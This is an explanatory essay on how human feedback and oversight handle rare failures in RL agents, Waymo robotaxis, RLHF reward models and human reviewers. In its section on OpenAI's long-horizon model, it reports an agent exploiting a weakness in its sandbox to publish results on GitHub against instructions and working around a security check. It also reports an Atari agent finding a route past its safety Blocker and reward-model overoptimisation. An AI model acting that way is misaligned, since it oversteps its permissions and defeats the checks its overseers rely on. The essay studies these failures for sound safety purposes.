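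Another group of agents received large penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked their actions, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of trying a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that avoids a mistake stops collecting examples of it, and further training can then make the agent forget to avoid it.

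The failure in Road Runner is more relevant to missing events. Agents in this game often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to what it was without supervision. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looked different from the rest of the game.

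A person would have recognised this death immediately, even without having seen one like it. The Blocker had learned from human judgements only about situations that came up during the first few hours. Every death that got past the Blocker also earned the agent points, which made it more likely to repeat the trick. A gap in the training data can therefore cause far more failures than the original frequency of the missing situation would suggest.

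The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Wrong labels, as well as missing examples, had evidently contributed to the deaths. Lapses of attention could have caused such labeling mistakes even in a slowed-down game.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

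C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to check one frame, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of frames per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

ρ was so low because a new agent attempts catastrophes all the time. After 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ was about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well would have taken 110 days of nonstop watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges the player can fall off, the researchers estimate at least a year, since the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms.

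The factor ρ is the reciprocal of the event's frequency, so interventions have the same problem as random labelling. As a system improves, someone has to watch longer before it makes another mistake to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest making the agent look for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulator, or calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The second idea would save a lot of time in a game with many safe rooms, but the program that calls the person must never overlook a new danger, and that is hard to guarantee when it has no examples of that danger.

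The chosen catastrophes were also easy for a person to prevent, because she could avert each one at the last moment without being good at the game. Many accidents can't be prevented that late. By the time a driver sees that a car is going too fast for an icy bend, taking over may no longer help.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Nobody in the car can take over, but the car can contact a remote assistance agent. The cars' encounters with school buses show how remote assistance differs from having a safety driver.

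In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

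Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up, and drove on to clear the way. Engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that makes waiting for a school bus take priority over clearing the way. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 related citations but no collisions.

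*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars safely dealt with thousands of school buses a week. On this account, the school bus was not a missing event. The cars had recognised the buses and slowed down or stopped for them, but a change to another part of the software led them to set off again too early. Engineers fixed the fault by changing the car's priorities, which doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right behaviour.

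The violations continued, however. By mid-January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 since the start of the school year. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the most recent ones to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every car had received the update. Either the update did not fully correct the fault, or the cars had other faults.

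The district had also tried to help Waymo collect examples. In early December, it lent the company seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo described the work as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions" and said that its cars had improved materially since the update. The test could add lights and stop arms of different makes to the data, but it could hardly reproduce everything that happens around a bus on a four-lane road in morning traffic.

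An assistant chief of the school district's police said that about 98 per cent of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. That figure may exaggerate how quickly human drivers learn from a correction compared with Waymo's software, because one driver meets only a few school buses, while Waymo's whole fleet runs on the same software and meets thousands. A fairer comparison would count violations per encounter, which can't be calculated from the 24 citations alone.

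### When the remote agent is wrong

The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended and students were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

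In active learning terms, the car had sent a label query about the right case. It had already chosen the right action, but the human feedback replaced it with the wrong one. The investigators have not yet determined why the agent gave this answer. Whatever the reason, a system that defers to a person when it is unsure can't be more reliable in those cases than the person is.

The Board describes remote assistance as information or advice for a vehicle that drives itself. Agents can do more than respond to the car's requests for help. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, as Land Line reported in *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). But this is still far from the job of a safety driver, who can notice a danger without a request from the car. An agent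 who only responds to requests can't correct an error the car makes with high confidence, because the car won't request help.

It is also unclear whether Waymo uses the agents' answers to train its cars. Neither the Board's report nor Waymo's recall report describes them as training data. If Waymo doesn't train on them, an answer affects one car for a few seconds, much as a correction typed into a chatbot affects only that conversation.

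In November 2026, the regulator opened another inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles, to check whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who reviews the recording.

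### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stopped in the road or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. The company suspended its service until Sunday evening, as Fortune reported in *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

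A traffic light without power was not new to the cars either. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat it as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but so many of them requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, which added to the congestion.

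A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the agents can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive each minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 10 minutes for an answer. The same agents would have no trouble on an ordinary day with five requests a minute. The number of staff a company needs therefore depends on how many cars could need help at once, and the company can't learn that from ordinary days or smaller power cuts. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages.

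The connection can fail as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile phone networks also went down, and that after an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of cars could lose contact with the people meant to help them. An analysis by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society adds that some cars were blocking one another. An agent who helps one car at a time may have to free a second car before the first can move.

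Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts in the area, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for firefighters and police officers. The update seems well suited to the problem. Agents had been answering practically the same question thousands of times, and one message saying that the lights in this part of the city had no power could have settled most of these cases. Human knowledge helps much more when the system can apply it to every car and intersection it concerns.

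Waymo announced these changes within days, before another outage of this size could test them. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that when a company gets its response to a blackout wrong, regulators should require some proof that it can handle an earthquake. Waymo can't wait for an earthquake to collect examples, so any such proof would have to come from simulations and exercises, which cover only what their designers think to include.

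A company can keep its cars away from a known danger that it hasn't yet taught them to handle. Waymo did this twice in 2026. Its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving because cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to a second NHTSA notice. These restrictions protect people immediately and need no training examples, but they also keep the cars from encountering these events. Waymo will therefore have to get most of its examples of flooded roads from other sources, such as test drivers or simulations.

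## Does feedback on a language model carry over to requests nobody rated?

Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads until its engineers have examples of them. The developers of a chatbot can't restrict its use in this way, because they don't know what people will ask. They collect people's judgements of the model's responses to a sample of requests, train the model on those judgements, and rely on the training to carry over to requests nobody rated.

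### From comparisons to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and nobody has to read the answers in the last stage.

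If r is the score, the reward model's prediction for two answers A and B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a customer asks whether to pay a supplier who has emailed new bank details. Answer A advises first phoning the supplier on a number the customer already has. Answer B tells the customer to pay. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and a training step moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70, and the step moves the scores closer together, by more than four times as much.

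The last stage includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model writes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set β to 0.05, which makes the penalty quite small. If the starting model gives an answer once in 22,000 times and the new model gives it nearly always, KL is about 10 and the penalty is 0.5. The change outweighs the penalty if that answer scores more than half a point above the usual one.

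### Scores for answers that nobody compared

A comparison changes the scores of other answers through shared features, much as a correction to the email filter does. Suppose that the reward model computes its score as w·h(A), where h(A) lists the features of answer A. When a person prefers A to B, a training step with step size η changes the score of any third answer C by

η(1 − P)(h(A) − h(B))·h(C)

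Any feature that both answers have cancels out in the difference h(A) − h(B), so the comparison contains no information about it.

Suppose there are three features: whether the answer mentions a check, whether it is polite, and whether it claims that the chatbot has phoned someone. A is (1,1,0) and B is (0,1,0), so the difference is (1,0,0). Suppose also that a chatbot that can't make phone calls gives answer C, "I've phoned your supplier, and the new details are correct". C is (1,1,1). The dot product of (1,0,0) with either A or C is 1, so C's score rises by as much as A's. The weight on the third feature stays at its initial value, because no answer in the comparisons had that feature. If that value is zero, the reward model gives the lie in C the same score as the good advice in A.

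C's score is therefore a guess, though the number alone doesn't show that. Real reward models compute their own features, which might separate advice from false claims even if no comparison shows the difference. Whether they do in a particular case depends on the model's earlier training.

### Requests unlike the rated ones

Kirk and colleagues tested how well RLHF works under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. They trained LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 sample summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. They then had it summarise news articles, and GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by people.

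The RLHF model summarised both Reddit posts and news articles better than the supervised model did. Both models did worse on the articles, by a similar amount, so RLHF wasn't clearly more robust. The reward model generalised well, agreeing with people's choices 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6 per cent on news summaries. People also agreed less with one another about the news summaries. The qualities of a good summary apparently don't depend much on whether the original is a post or an article.

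In a second task, the models followed written instructions. Performance fell about equally for the RLHF and supervised models on a varied collection of new requests, but it fell far more for the supervised model on requests with several steps that build on one another. Kirk and colleagues concluded that RLHF may have a greater advantage when new requests differ more from the training data, though they called the results mixed after accounting for how well each model did on familiar requests.

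Part of the difference may come from the data rather than the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, a 2025 paper on decision-making tasks, traces much of the memorisation in supervised fine-tuning to training data that repeat the same instructions. When the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on those tasks.

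For safety training, the choice of method can make a large difference even when the data are the same. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA to refuse harmful requests, using a mixture of general and safety preferences. They compared five ways of using this feedback:

- PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm in the last stage of ordinary RLHF.
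- DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.
- KTO uses single answers marked as good or bad.
- ORPO combines preferences with supervised fine-tuning in one step.
- Best-of-16 leaves the supervised model as it is, has it write 16 answers, and picks the one with the highest reward score.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the models were not trained on the other two collections.

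| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

ORPO and PPO look almost equally safe on the familiar collection, so a developer who tested only on familiar requests would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. On DataAdvisor, however, the ORPO model answered half of the harmful requests and the PPO model almost none. At the same setting, none of the models refused more than 2.2 per cent of harmless requests, so they did not achieve their safety results by refusing everything.

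The supervised model's result is less informative because that model was trained without safety data. The judge was another language model, although it agreed with human annotators on 98.4 per cent of the safety judgements they checked. Janiak and colleagues also acknowledge that safety datasets cover so many subjects that it is hard to say which requests are outside the training data. Nobody had rated the DataAdvisor requests, but raters may have seen many similar ones.

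### Reward models on other people's preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on six collections of preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The collections differ in their requests, their style of answers and the instructions for labelling. The team trained a small reward model on the labels in one half of a collection, then used it to label the other half for training a larger model. They then measured whether the larger model was more accurate than the small one, on the same collection and on the others.

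A model's gain on the collection it was trained on poorly predicted its gains on others. One model beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness collection it was trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another. Le and colleagues suspect that training shifts the model's features towards whatever distinguishes answers in one collection and away from features that would help on others. They therefore added a penalty for moving the features too far from those of the original model. In one test, this raised the gain on an unfamiliar collection from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But another model trained with the penalty gained 4.69 points on one unfamiliar collection and lost 2.61 on another, although both were supposed to be about helpfulness.

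In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that reward models score about 20 points lower on their new benchmark than on its widely used predecessor. They collected new requests from people, whereas most benchmarks reuse requests from existing tests. They also deliberately made the benchmark harder, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar requests alone.

### Answers unlike the rated ones

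A reward model may also have to score unfamiliar answers to familiar requests, because training changes the language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model trains too long against the same reward model.

This would have required a huge number of human judgements, so the team used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs. Next, they optimised a language model for a small model's score while tracking the large model's score. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

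For best-of-n, where the program picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of KL, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the one in the penalty). The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers gives a true score of 0.99 and the best of 1,000 gives 1.25, but the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. Gao and colleagues found their formula using n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

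Random error in the scores can explain only part of this. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true score 1 point above average. Choosing higher-scoring answers yields half the improvement the scores indicate, but it should never lower the average true score. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors must have some other pattern. Plausibly, the search reaches answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward model's errors are larger and some raise the score.

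More comparisons helped only beyond about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once brought none. The penalty for drifting from the starting model made the model stop closer to it, but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

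Developers still face this problem, although the models in this experiment are old. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a model's answers gradually move away from the reward model's training data, both during training and after release. It recommends watching for unusually high scores that independent checks don't support, and testing the model with something other than the reward model used to train it.

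### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the rated answers include the kinds of answer the trained model will produce. It can be good at the start of training and poor by the end.

Suppose the starting model claims to have made a phone call in one answer out of a million. A set of 64,000 comparisons contains 128,000 answers, so it has about a 12 per cent chance of including such a claim. If the model writes three million answers during training, it has a 95 per cent chance of making the claim at least once. If the reward model overrates the claim, training will then make it more common, and by the end it could appear in one answer out of ten. The Atari agent that found a way past the Blocker kept using it for the same reason.

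In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback carries over to new cases if the comparisons cover the reward model's features well enough. They assume that the reward model is linear in those features, as in the phone call example. Under this coverage condition, the bound on the gap between results in training and on new cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. In the phone call example, no two compared answers differ in whether they claim a call, which presumably violates the condition. Adding more comparisons of the same kind would not change the weight on that feature.

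A similar condition applies to supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simplified model that such training carries over to new requests if the ways of answering those requests need are common enough in the training data. With K possible ways, each one needed must make up at least 1/log K of the training answers. For K = 1,000, that is about 14 per cent (with natural logarithms), so at most six of the thousand can be common enough. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so training might also carry over to requests that need rarer ways of answering.

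Coverage may also explain why best-of-16 did so badly on DataAdvisor, although it used the same reward model as PPO. Best-of-16 can only pick a refusal if the supervised model has written one, and that model answered 91 per cent of the harmful requests. When the 16 answers were made more varied by using more random wording, best-of-16 answered 74 per cent of the harmful requests instead of 88 per cent. PPO changes the model itself, so refusals rewarded on some requests can become more likely on others.

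### Feedback on the newest answers

Developers can restore coverage by having people compare answers from the latest version of the model. Suppose someone compares the false claim C with the good advice A, which have the same score so far, so P is 0.5. The person chooses A. The difference between the answers is (0,0,−1), so with η = 0.5, the weight on claiming a phone call drops from 0 to −0.25. This comparison contains information that none of the older ones did. DAgger is similar, since its expert labels the situations that the newest policy gets into.

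Fresh comparisons are less useful if the model now nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because most pairs will differ very little and the formula will barely change any score. This could happen in practice, since Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made the summaries for a given post much less varied. A developer could also have people compare the model's new answers with those of an older version. Given Gao's threshold of 2,000 comparisons, a small batch would probably not be enough to train a new reward model, although it might be enough to correct an existing one.

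The experiment by Janiak and colleagues partly compares training on old answers with training on new ones. DPO learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas PPO learned from answers that the model wrote during training. PPO did better on DataAdvisor and DPO did better on BeaverTails, so training on new answers had no consistent advantage. However, no person rated the new answers. A reward model trained on the fixed set of pairs scored them, so the experiment does not show whether new human feedback would help.

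Nie and colleagues' adversarial rounds are closer to fresh feedback, because people wrote each round's cases to fool the newest model. Training on a round helped far more with that round's own cases than with later ones, so new feedback was useful but quickly went out of date.

### Failures that developers found in use

Ratings of single answers may not cover what a model does over several hours of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures of a model built to work on its own for long periods. The company's tests had missed these failures, and staff found them during limited internal use.

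In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but submissions to the benchmark it was working on were meant to go on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment it was running in, then published its results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to get solutions that others had submitted privately and worked around a security check that blocked it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole is not. Someone who rated the steps one by one might have approved all of them.

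OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that the model became worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, and trained it to retain them. A monitoring program now reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Users can also see more of what the model is doing. Only the training changes the model's parameters, so only the training could carry over to situations in which the monitor flags nothing.

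To test the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be low severity. But these were old cases, and the safeguards had been designed for such failures. One action judged minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop. It did no harm because it timed out, which seems to have been luck rather than a sign of low severity.

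When staff used the model again on new cases for several weeks, it never seriously circumvented the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions this included, so outsiders can't work out how rare such an event has become. The company also made all the changes together, so it is unclear whether the model now tries to get around restrictions less often or the monitor stops it in time.

### Testing a correction on new cases

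*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, reports a more thorough test, though of failures that researchers already knew well. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train ten failures out of small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already presented an agent for a similar purpose.

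People chose and checked the benchmarks, three to five for each failure, but supplied no ratings during this search. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. It could not see the test questions. Another benchmark, which the agents did not know about, showed whether the correction carried over.

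Feedback carried over for all ten failures, in the sense that the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark each time. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, a program called Petri generated new situations and held conversations with the model, while a judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for hidden instructions, but only from 7.5 to about 5.7 for deception. Yet according to Anthropic, which supported the research, the agents had closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the deception benchmarks. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the correction seems to have worked much better on the benchmarks than in the new conversations.

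Using several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When agents worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that tested for the same failure, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, and gave each of three teams of agents a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not seen. Some methods scored well simply because the model refused more requests, including harmless ones.

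A developer who corrects a model after an incident by training it on the recorded failure, and then replays that failure to check the result, could get a perfect score even if the model's behavior on other requests has barely changed. It would be better to write many variants of the incident, train on some kinds, and test on the others.

Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, put together about 2,400 training examples in 60 hours of trial and error. The model trained on these examples scored 65 per cent in Petri's conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for Petri's score, so this result is weaker evidence of carry-over than the tests on the small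 models.

Chen and colleagues point out that none of this helps with a failure that has no benchmark, because the agents then have no score to improve. A benchmark may not exist, they say, because the failure is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The failure in OpenAI's model was new. Its predecessors had given up when they met a restriction, and staff had to see the new behaviour in use before they could write a test for it.

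## Do people notice rare failures when they review a system?

Feedback can correct a failure only if someone notices it, as OpenAI's staff did. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even if they are looking for them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

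Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many such misses are slips. People who almost never see a target get used to answering "absent" quickly, and they catch many of these errors if they can correct their last answer. This seems to be true only of easy searches. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in harder searches, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct an answer.

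### Airports and breast screening

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty items appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and when they did appear, players found them only 27 per cent of the time. Players may have known the rare items less well, but the result suggests that regularly finding common failures doesn't keep a reviewer alert to rare ones.

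In breast screening, about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1 per cent of all cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, so those 7 were visible.

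The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less motivated. But it could also have made them more willing to report doubtful cases, since a false alarm had no consequences.

### Why people miss what is rare

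In signal detection theory, each case gives a reviewer some amount of evidence of a failure, and she flags the case if the evidence exceeds her threshold. She may miss more failures because she has become worse at telling them from ordinary cases, or because she has raised her threshold.

Suppose the evidence a reviewer sees is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for ordinary cases and 2.85 for failures. If she flags cases above a threshold of 2.33, she catches 70 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary cases. If she lowers the threshold to 1.5, she catches 91 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 6.7 per cent of ordinary cases.

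*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was considerably higher (a standardised effect size of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true effect on thresholds may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished.

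Raising the threshold for reporting a rare failure is often sensible, because someone who thinks she has seen something extremely rare is usually mistaken. But a high threshold is a bad policy when missing a failure does far more harm than a false alarm.

The threshold may not explain everything. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the session, but their false alarms rose only from 20 to 27 per cent. Chen and Howe infer that the radiologists were also worse at recognising cancer when it was rare. People also look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

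### Inserting known targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and others later tried. Interrupting the search with bursts of pictures in which targets were common, and telling people immediately whether they were right, worked. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Chen and Howe describe one experiment with bursts, in which targets appeared in 2 per cent of 1,000 ordinary pictures and in 50 per cent of the pictures in ten bursts of 40. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures.

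Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by inserting known targets throughout. They compared this with double reading, in which two people read every mammogram, as in Australian breast screening. In the new method, one person read each picture, and readers spent the time saved on extra pictures that always contained a target. In tests with imitation tumours, the inserted targets increased both hits and false alarms, and Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. They had only 14 first readers, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

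In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Inserting extra targets helped the students find more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed rare. But when people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the inserted targets.

Many countries already require airport scanners to insert fake weapons into images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker's results suggest that this could also help screeners find real weapons that resemble the fake ones. This method can't do much to help reviewers notice a failure that nobody has seen, because nobody has an example to insert.

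Training people on ordinary cases avoids this problem. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless objects instead of threats. In four experiments, they could then search simulated bags effectively by ruling out what they knew to be safe. But cabin bags contain a fairly limited range of things, and nobody could learn every kind of acceptable chatbot answer this way.

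### Accepting the machine's answer

Reviewers of a learning system often see its output before forming their own judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

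*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. The AI marked some harmless features of blood vessels as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. The table compares the results by the readers' level of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans called normal, no AI | Same scans called normal, false AI mark |
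|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. The brain scan results are less certain because each percentage comes from only 30 readings. A product in use should give wrong advice much less often than 12 times in 40, so people might be even less prepared for it.

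*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied a commercial AI program and the mistakes it actually made. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and read them again with the program six weeks later. With the program, they found 16 cancers they had missed the first time, but missed 39 they had found the first time. They also recalled far fewer healthy women for further tests.

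A wrong suggestion can change what people do even when they have judged the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates written by a language model. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed their recommendation to match the estimate. If a developer used those recommendations as training labels, the new model would learn from the language model's error.

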